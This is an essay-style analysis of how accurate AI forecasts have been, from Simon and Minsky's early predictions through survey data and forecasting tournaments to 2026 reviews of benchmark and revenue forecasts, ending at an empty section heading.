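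When Tetlock went back to the experts in *Expert Political Judgment* whose predictions had failed, many did not think they had been wrong. Some said they had been almost right. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power, for example, could point out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Others said only the timing was off and the event could still happen. Some blamed a shock nobody could have foreseen, or said the conditions attached to their forecast had never been met. Others argued that they had made the right mistake, since overestimating a threat was safer than underestimating it.

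Any of these defences may be true in a particular case, since unlikely things do happen and some forecasts really are a year early. But experts used them far more when their forecasts had failed than when they had succeeded, which suggests bias, because someone whose forecast narrowly came true has just as much reason to say "I was almost wrong". Tetlock also found that hedgehogs relied on these defences more than foxes did.

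The excuse "only the timing was off" does the most to protect a bold AI forecaster. It turns "by 2025" into "soon", so a forecast that people would have noticed either way becomes one they will notice only if it comes true. The forecaster can reuse it at every deadline. The *r* in the inequality should therefore count only the misses that people accept as misses. If people remember 41% as many misses as hits, and the forecaster persuades them that half of those weren't misses, the call with a 10% chance is worth making when the gain from a hit is just 1.9 times the loss from a miss.

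The excuse works equally well for predictions of collapse. Someone who has said every year that the AI industry is about to run out of money can say that investors have merely delayed the collapse. Including a deadline in the resolution criteria would stop this.

### The famous misses

Audiences remember at least some misses. People still quote the failed forecasts that the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky made in the 1960s and 1970s, which are among the best-known lines in the field. They also still repeat the deep learning researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that "people should stop training radiologists now". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, collects quotations like these and labels them either "falsified" or "open", with no label for predictions that came true.

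All three men gave a time limit, which was 20 years for Simon, three to eight for Minsky and five for Hinton. Madey and Gilovich's results would lead us to expect time limits in the misses that people remember. But these examples are weak support for that, because an undated forecast can't clearly fail and would never get onto such a list.

The famous misses are also vivid. Minsky promised a machine with the intelligence of an average human being, and Hinton told a profession to stop training people. Perhaps audiences remember striking statements whether or not they come true. People also remembered Marcus's sceptical remark, "pure fantasy". AI researchers' median forecast of about 2054 for solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was a much larger error than many of the famous misses, but it hasn't become famous.

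Research on memory gives this idea some support. In *The least likely of times* (2005), psychologists asked some participants to recall any instance of a kind of event and others to recall an atypical one. Both groups recalled equally atypical instances. If this holds for forecasts, a person asked to think of an AI prediction will think of an extreme one and will have a poor idea of what most forecasters were saying. In *Predictions and declarative memory encoding* (2026), Raykov and colleagues tested people's memory for idioms with expected or unexpected endings ("Don't count your chickens before they cook") and for objects in likely or unlikely places. People best remembered the very expected and the very unexpected. A bold forecast is already unexpected when someone makes it, years before anybody knows whether it will come true.

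Vividness can't be the whole explanation, because Madey and Gilovich's hits and misses were equally vivid and people still remembered the hits better. But vividness may matter more in public life. If so, people will remember a bold call whether it comes true or fails, so *r* is close to one and making the call is riskier than the usual complaint implies. However, people can remember a prediction without remembering that it was wrong. Someone may know that Hinton said something dramatic about radiologists and have no idea what happened next.

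### How to find out

None of these experiments tested memory for public forecasts about AI, and perhaps no study has. Such a study would not be very hard to run. Researchers could choose questions about AI that will have clear answers within a year, such as whether a company will release a certain product, and write two opposite forecasts for each. Each participant would see only one, chosen at random, so whatever happened, one group would have read a hit and the other a miss. Researchers would also vary whether the forecast gave a date or only "soon", and whether its language was vivid or dull.

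A year later, the researchers would first ask participants what they remembered without prompting, then show them a list that included forecasts nobody had made. Responses to the invented forecasts would show how much of the apparent memory was guessing, which Patel and colleagues' recognition test could not do. Participants would also say whether each forecast came true and how likely it had seemed when they first read it, which the researchers would compare with what they said then. This would measure forgetting and hindsight bias in the same people. The study would need about 1,100 people in each group, with one forecast each, to reliably detect a difference as small as 25% versus 20%.

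If people remembered hits better than misses only when the forecasts were undated, Madey and Gilovich's explanation would hold for AI. If people remembered vivid forecasts best whether or not they came true, the complaint about selective memory would be mostly wrong. But this experiment would test only what people remember after reading a forecast once. To learn how repetition affects memory, researchers would also have to follow real forecasts from publication and count how often journalists, rivals and the forecasters themselves mentioned each one before and after its deadline.

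## What does the record of AI predictions before 2022 show?

AI is old enough that its early forecasts have reached their deadlines. The best-known come from a few pioneers. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) contains four ten-year predictions that Herbert Simon had announced at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh the previous November. Simon and Allen Newell had helped write one of the first programs that could prove theorems. The other pioneers in the table are I. J. Good, a mathematician and codebreaker, Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

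| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer "will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules forbid it | 1967 | Miss: Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Miss |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will write music that critics credit with "considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Arguable |
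| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about programs | 1967 | Miss |
| Simon, 1960 or 1965 | Within 20 years, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 or 1985 | Miss |
| Good, 1965 | It is "more probable than not" that someone will build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century | 2000 | Miss |
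| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | About 1997 | Miss |
| Minsky, as quoted in 1970 | In three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1978 | Miss, if Minsky said it |
| Moravec, 1988 | Enough computing power for a humanlike machine in a "$10 million supercomputer before 2010", and in a personal computer costing $1,000 by 2030 | 2010 and 2030 | First part a hit |

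Some of these forecasts are harder to grade than they look. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints Simon's remark, from the same talk, that a competent judge had already found one computer's music "aesthetically interesting". A generous grader could call the music forecast a hit almost from the day Simon made it. The theorem forecast was 29 years late if the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that a program solved in 1996, counts as important, and 59 years late if only the mathematical results of 2026 do.

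Critics attacked the talk at once. The mathematician Richard Bellman (1958), in *Letter to the Editor*, offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, he also thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without defining those words. His principle is shrewd about undated forecasts, because a single machine can refute someone who says "never", while an enthusiast can keep saying "not yet". But Simon had named a year, and people noticed. In a reminiscence in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, one person remembers him mainly for the chess forecast.

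People usually date Simon's forecast about "any work" to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960 and thinks critics exaggerate it. Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at every job, because the term only means that the machines' lead is smallest in those jobs. The context therefore softens his forecast about employment, but not his claim about what machines would be able to do.

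Good at least gave something like a probability. If "more probable than not" meant 51%, the failed forecast has a Brier score of 0.26, barely worse than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. Good's other forecasts make this one look less careful. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 Good guessed 1978 for an "explosive development in science", and in 1970 about 1994, give or take ten years, for an ultraintelligent machine. Between 1959 and 1970, the central date moved from 1979 to 1994.

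### The quotation Minsky denied

The most famous failed AI forecast may never have been made. The journalist Brad Darrach attributed it to Minsky in a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky vehemently denied the quotation and wrote a long rebuttal. Bertram Raphael, a researcher who had spent much time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotes were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot could travel about the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

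Minsky later claimed to have agreed with a colleague, John McCarthy, that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to 400 years. The earliest evidence of this that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions still attributes the 1970 quotation to Minsky. If his denial of the quotation was honest, a reporter exaggerated his view, and what forecasters gain from boldness would not explain the exaggeration.

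### A forecast about hardware

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions also marks Moravec's forecast as falsified, because humanlike AI had not arrived by 2010. But the sentence in the table, from Moravec's book *Mind Children*, predicts only when enough computing power would become affordable, and on that point Moravec did well. The book estimated that humanlike AI would need 10 trillion operations a second. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reports that Virginia Tech had just reached that speed by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million.

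Moravec also describes how his predicted date moved. In 1974 it was ten years away, given an effort like the Apollo programme. By the end of the 1970s it was 20 years away, given an effort like the one that went into nuclear weapons. By the mid-1980s neither effort was in prospect, and he extrapolated the falling price of computers to get a date of 2020 or 2030. Although these dates look bold now, his colleagues in the 1970s thought his estimate of the necessary computing power "horribly pessimistic", because McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, held that existing computers were fast enough and only the theory was missing.

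### What the quiet researchers thought

A list of famous forecasts is a poor guide to what most researchers believed. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no timetable for human-level AI. A list of bad predictions would also omit cautious remarks like those of Claude Shannon and John Pierce. Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that imitating the brain's nerve cells would probably not produce spectacular results within a decade or two. At a panel in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

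The first serious attempt to look beyond the famous quotations was a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled it by searching the literature. The Singularity Institute, a group worried about the dangers of advanced AI and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid for their work. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI.

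Stuart Armstrong turned each of these predictions into a single year. He replaced a range with its midpoint and kept any year given a 50% probability. For a group of experts, he used the median expert's date. Many cases required judgement. "Within thirty years", for example, could be a range with a midpoint 15 years away or a deadline 30 years away. Armstrong also included his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, although he no longer stood by it.

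### Always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories with these dates. One is the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from their own deaths. They could estimate the forecaster's likely date of death for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those predictions (22%) fell within five years of it, before or after. AI Impacts used a cleaned version of the data to test whether older forecasters predicted shorter waits. If the law held, 30-year-olds would expect AI in about 50 years and 70-year-olds in about ten. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation of −.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero.

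Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the other theory, that forecasters always put AI about 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). They mention the cynical explanation that such a date makes a forecaster's work sound relevant but arrives too late to embarrass them during their career.

An honest forecaster could produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks that AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year should predict an even chance of AI within 20 years, and should still predict an even chance within 20 years when asked next year or the year after. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes more generally that some reasonable beliefs about the date look the same after time has passed. So the cluster is weak evidence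 about forecasters' motives, but it does suggest that they were not learning much from each decade's research, because otherwise the typical wait should have changed.

### The wrong column

The most quoted result, from Armstrong and Sotala (2012), was that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, which suggested that knowing about AI did not help people forecast it. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the result came from misreading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

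Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert, but did have one for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" or on another basis, such as a model or a philosophical argument. The "expert authority" label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which matched the numbers of supposed experts and non-experts. The label covered experts who gave no reasons, as well as non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An expert who explained a prediction with a model was counted as a non-expert.

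Five people, including Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were therefore in both groups. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. AI Impacts had separately sorted the forecasters into four groups by line of work. After Grace found the error, Armstrong charted how long each of these groups expected to wait for AI. The table combines his figures with median dates from AI Impacts. AGI (artificial general intelligence) researchers work directly on human-level AI.

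| | Median date, forecasts since 2000 | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, though the "everyone else" group had fewer than ten people. The cluster around 20 years remains, mainly among AGI researchers and futurists. The test of the Maes-Garreau law is unaffected because it never used the faulty column. The wide disagreement also remains, and gaps of 50 years between two forecasters are common.

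Another argument in the 2012 paper is also flawed. Armstrong and Sotala compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with the rest, found a similar spread of waiting times, and concluded that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as earlier ones. But AI Impacts pointed out that short predictions fail first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in ten years, one in 20 and one in 30. By 2011, six of the nine predictions have failed, and half of those six are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of the original nine. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter waiting times than the full set even if forecasters' habits haven't changed, so a similar spread means that habits probably have changed.

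### Who speaks up

Somebody chose to publish each of these predictions, or a journalist or interviewer drew it out. To find out whether they lean towards early dates, we need to know what similar people think when they haven't volunteered an opinion. AI Impacts cut the 95 forecasts to 65 by removing entries such as duplicates and survey results, then compared the people behind them with people of similar backgrounds who had answered surveys.

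AI Impacts made seven comparisons between surveys and public forecasters. In three, the people surveyed came from several backgrounds, and their median fell within the range of medians for the matching public forecasters. In the other four, the survey median was 7 years later for people at a 2009 AGI conference, 11 years later for AI researchers interviewed by the blogger Alexander Kruel, 23 years later for a group mostly from outside the field, and 2 years earlier for the AGI researchers Kruel interviewed. On average, these four surveys gave dates about ten years later.

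That average depends heavily on one comparison, the 23-year gap for people outside AI. AI Impacts gives their median public forecast as 2062 in one place and 2101 in another. With 2101, the survey date is 16 years earlier than the public one instead of 23 years later. Leaving that comparison out reduces the average gap to about five years. Kruel's interviews also count both as a survey and as public statements, which should make the two look more alike than they are. And someone who says in public that AI will exist by 2060 enters the data as 2060, even if they expect it in 2030, which makes public forecasters look more cautious than they are. A gap of five to 15 years seems a fair guess, and the data don't support a much narrower range.

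The gap can arise without anyone exaggerating. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The other five are describing a world without it and may have no reason to mention it. Someone who collected predictions from the ten books would find a median in the 2020s, although the median author expects human-level AI around 2050.

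The people who collect forecasts can also bias the record. Kurzweil has publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. The data included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but not Kapor's. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or Kruel's interviews. The people who commissioned the search had ties to that circle and to the website that published most of the interviews, so searchers with other connections might have found rather different forecasts.

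### The poll of 1972

The best evidence that early AI researchers were more cautious than their reputation suggests is a poll that the British AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years.

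By contrast, AI Impacts has six public forecasts from before 1980, and all six put human-level AI less than 30 years away. The median wait in the whole collection was 30 years, so the chance of six typical forecasters all falling below it is 1 in 64. The poll offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so some respondents who chose 50 may have had 30 in mind. Even if all of them meant less than 30, six people picked at random from the poll would all have expected AI within 30 years only about 4% of the time.

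Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer in 1972, 50 years, was further away than the median in almost every survey since. That put the date at 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. People still argue about whether today's AI has the intelligence of an adult human, but the median respondent in 1972 was much more accurate than Simon or Good. Grace concludes that researchers did not simply predict "twenty years" every year after the field began.

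All this fits selective publication, with enthusiasts writing articles and giving speeches while doubters gave their views only when surveyed. But at least three other explanations are plausible.

The first is timing. Simon, Good and Minsky made their forecasts between 1957 and 1970, and by 1972 the field had suffered some disappointments. In 1966 a government committee reported that it saw no near prospect of useful machine translation of general scientific text, and funding for machine translation collapsed. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) called machines "still remote" from the complexity of human thought. The same people might have given much earlier dates in 1960, but there is no survey from that year to check.

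Researchers in 1972 may also have had reasons to sound cautious. Michie was one of ten men who met in Italy that June to discuss the dangers of machine intelligence. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, argues that participants were disingenuous when they said it was too early to speculate about how their work would affect society, and that threats to their funding were one motive. This evidence is about the meeting, not the poll, but a scientist worried about looking like a crank could also shade an answer on a questionnaire.

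Finally, AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to go into AI, which would make the field's insiders too optimistic even if they all answered every survey. AGI researchers do give dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, though this could also be because they know more. Selection fits the modern forecasts better than it fits Michie's poll, whose respondents were mostly insiders.

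The comparison with the poll is more striking, but the comparison with the modern surveys is better evidence of selective publication, because its public statements come from roughly the same years as the surveys. The gap between the surveys and the public statements is also much smaller. Correcting the public forecasts for it would add perhaps a decade to dates that already differ from one another by 50 years.

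### Four grades for Kurzweil

A single forecast such as Good's can't show whether someone forecasts well. Kurzweil has a longer track record, because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists many predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years.

In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and found 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. That is 78% correct, or 86% if the essentially correct predictions are included. Armstrong later organised volunteers from the online forum LessWrong to grade the 2009 predictions. They judged roughly half right and half wrong, which Armstrong thought pretty good for ten-year forecasts. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 statements by Kurzweil about 2019 and judged more than half of them false. In a 2022 review of well-known futurists, Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at about 7%.

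The grades disagree partly because people graded different forecasts, and a 20-year forecast is harder than a ten-year one. They also depend on who does the grading. When Kurzweil grades himself, he knows what he meant by each sentence, which helps to settle honest ambiguities but also makes it easy to find an excuse. Graders can also count predictions differently, since a paragraph about computers in the classroom can be one prediction or six. None of them could tell whether the hits were surprising, because Kurzweil gave no probabilities.

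One forecast is enough to show how far the reading can move the score. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a $1,000 computing device would be "approximately equal to the computational ability of the human brain". In 2019 a graphics card at about that price could do around 13 trillion ordinary calculations a second, or just over 100 trillion of the less precise kind that AI programs use. Whether that matches a brain depends on whose estimate of the brain we use:

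- With Moravec's estimate from the 1980s, 10 trillion operations a second, the forecast is a hit.
- With Moravec's later estimate of 100 trillion, it is a hit only if the less precise calculations count.
- With Kurzweil's own estimate, 20,000 trillion, it is a miss by a factor of more than 100.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions combines this forecast with another, that computers would routinely pass the Turing test, and counts the two as a single miss because computers did not routinely pass it. The hardware forecast can therefore be scored as a hit, a near miss, a bad miss, or part of a miss caused by a different forecast.

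Moravec and Kurzweil both predicted the price of computing better than they predicted what computers would be able to do. That is at least consistent with *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), which examined five cases, including Kurzweil's, and concluded that models do better than expert judgement. Computing costs had followed a steady trend for decades, which a model can extend, but nobody had a comparable trend for humanlike ability.

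### Sceptics who missed

The most famous early sceptic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote a scathing report on AI for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He remarked that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later, an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him, to the delight of AI researchers. Dreyfus replied that he had been describing the programs of the day, not making a prediction.

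The rest of the report is hard to grade for the same reason. Muehlhauser thinks that Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons, but that he often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when the context shows he meant a computer using those methods. A literal grader would mark such a claim wrong as soon as any computer did it, while a charitable grader would mark it right because the computers that eventually succeeded worked differently.

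Other sceptics were more clearly wrong. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, but Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. The same year, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players 19 years later, in 2016. People use Simon's chess forecast, which was off by 30 years, as a warning rather than Hut's Go forecast, which was off by about 80.

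Surveys can also be too cautious. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* recounts a 2016 survey in which Grace asked AI scientists when AI would be able to do various tasks, and 352 answered. Their median estimate for when AI would write a good high-school essay was 2026, but ChatGPT was doing students' homework before the end of 2022.

The boldest sceptical forecast, that human-level AI is impossible, hardly appears in these statistics. Wang and Potter collected 257 predictions, but Armstrong and Sotala could use only the 95 that implied a date, so forecasts of "never" were left out. This makes the average public forecast earlier than what people were saying, and it keeps those who said "never" out of any table of misses.

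In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, made a sceptical forecast that anyone could score. He bet McCarthy and other AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a chess match within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978.

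## Have recent AI forecasts been too bold or too cautious?

Most of the AI predictions on record from before 2022 are ones that people chose to make in public. Since about 2019, several organisations have instead asked groups of people the same questions about AI, each with a deadline. Every answer counts, so nobody can pick out only the correct ones afterwards, and enough deadlines have passed to show whether the groups were too bold or too cautious.

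### Better test scores, fewer papers

Metaculus is a website that combines thousands of volunteers' forecasts on public questions. In 2023 its staff argued with critics about whether its AI forecasts were any better than guessing. An outside analysis had put their average Brier score at 0.237, close to the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%. Metaculus replied that the analysis covered only some of the questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the crowd scored 0.207, and a version that gives more weight to users with good records scored 0.182.

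These scores are better than they look. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability *p* expects a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is worse than 0.207 whenever *p* is between 30% and 70%. Metaculus simulated its 64 questions assuming a perfectly calibrated crowd, and the crowd scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. The score is therefore consistent with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to establish it, and Metaculus was evaluating forecasts from its own platform.

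Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested whether the crowd expected too much or too little, which a Brier score doesn't show. The test used the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023, out of 111 that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. For each question, Prieto looked at where the outcome fell in the crowd's probability distribution. If the crowd had no bias, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. Taken together, the outcomes fitted that pattern.

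The overall result hid two opposite errors. The crowd underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the share values of technology companies, were also slightly too high, but that could be chance. Prieto doubts that all these indicators reveal much about AI. One tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Such problems are less likely to explain the error on benchmarks.

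Other forecasts from the period also put test scores too low. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) looks back at a contest on four benchmarks, including MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). The organiser recalls that the first year's results on these two were at the far upper end of what the hired forecasters had thought possible. But when Alexander went through all 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI scientists, he judged the forecasts "just right". Until 2023, then, the consensus underestimated progress on tests and was roughly right, or expected progress a little too soon, on most other things.

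### Experts against superforecasters

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran to collect forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to four AI results that happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

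| Result that happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on AI, but not on the tournament as a whole. Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and could easily be due to chance. Both groups clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did not beat two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue.

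The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving numbers or unlikely events that did not happen. The type of question may also help explain why superforecasters did badly on AI. They earned their title on questions about world politics, where expecting little change often works well, but the same habit leads to poor forecasts when test scores are climbing fast.

Forecasts about climate technology suggest that the AI experts may have been more accurate because they were optimistic about their field, not because they knew more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, the experts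 expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The two fields had different experts, but if people tend to join fields they are optimistic about, experts will look well informed whenever their field moves quickly.

### A crowd that expected fast progress

The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI for the public, surveyed 421 people around the end of 2024, recruiting them mostly through its newsletter and X. Most had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what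 happened.

| | When asked | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
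| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were far more accurate about benchmarks than the people in the 2022 tournament, although they were forecasting only a year ahead. They also had some help. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% soon after the survey opened, so people who answered late had less far to extrapolate. A separate group of 22 forecasters came to much the same answer, 42.4%, in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*

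The respondents' worst miss was on revenue. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date because OpenAI's share of it came from August 2024, and by December the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from the correct starting point would have given only $19.2 billion, far short of the actual $30.4 billion. Epoch AI remarks that this group was probably more bullish about AI's near future than almost anyone in the world, yet it expected only about half the actual revenue. The group overestimated public concern, however, expecting more than three times the actual level.

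The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Together the forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters by.

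People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than everyone else, but were about as accurate overall. Those who expected them later scored slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra ranked third out of the 421 forecasters but shared the crowd's largest error. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

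### Eighteen months, as scored by Todd

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. That August, he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in the AI industry, as well as 60 superforecasters. In October 2026 Todd compared his own forecasts, and those of experts, superforecasters, the public and company leaders, with what had happened.

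| | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest coding task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% |
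| Annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for all leading companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July |

The hours in the third row are the time a skilled person needs for a task, based on tests by the research group METR. The experts' figure for LiveCodeBench Pro comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute noticed almost immediately that this forecast was too cautious. Soon after the survey closed, a new OpenAI model reached 33%, a score the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030.

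Todd's benchmark forecasts were bolder than most of the panel's but still too cautious. The FrontierMath forecast was 32% for 2026 and 97% for 2030, and AI progress ran more than three years ahead of it. In mathematics research, the median AI researcher had expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major open problem. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027, a forecast Todd now calls "woefully off".

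Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Predictions of mass unemployment by 2026 were wrong. Sceptics who expected the economy to carry on much as before were right about that, even if they were wrong about mathematics.

Todd traces the errors to two mistakes. AI had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the new pace would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also treated rising scores as if they followed a straight line. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32% in two years. Somebody who sees the first step and expects two more points every six months would forecast only 10%.

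#### Why company leaders erred the other way

Only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that someone who heard them say "six months" and assumed six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

AI company leaders see models before the public does and decide what their companies build next, so they know more than outsiders. They also gain from optimism, as analysts do when their employer is selling the shares. Superforecasters had neither the inside information nor this incentive. Having both would produce forecasts like the leaders', which are close to the truth but slightly too early.

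But the rule of thumb has two readings. Leaders may be up to a year late, or they may take up to three times as long as they say. For a prediction six months ahead, both mean a delay of up to a year. For one five years ahead, the first means a delay of up to one year and the second up to ten, and we can't tell from the last 18 months which is right. Leaders also choose which predictions to make in interviews, whereas LEAP asks a fixed list of questions, so there is more room to pick and choose among the leaders' predictions.

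#### Marking one's own work

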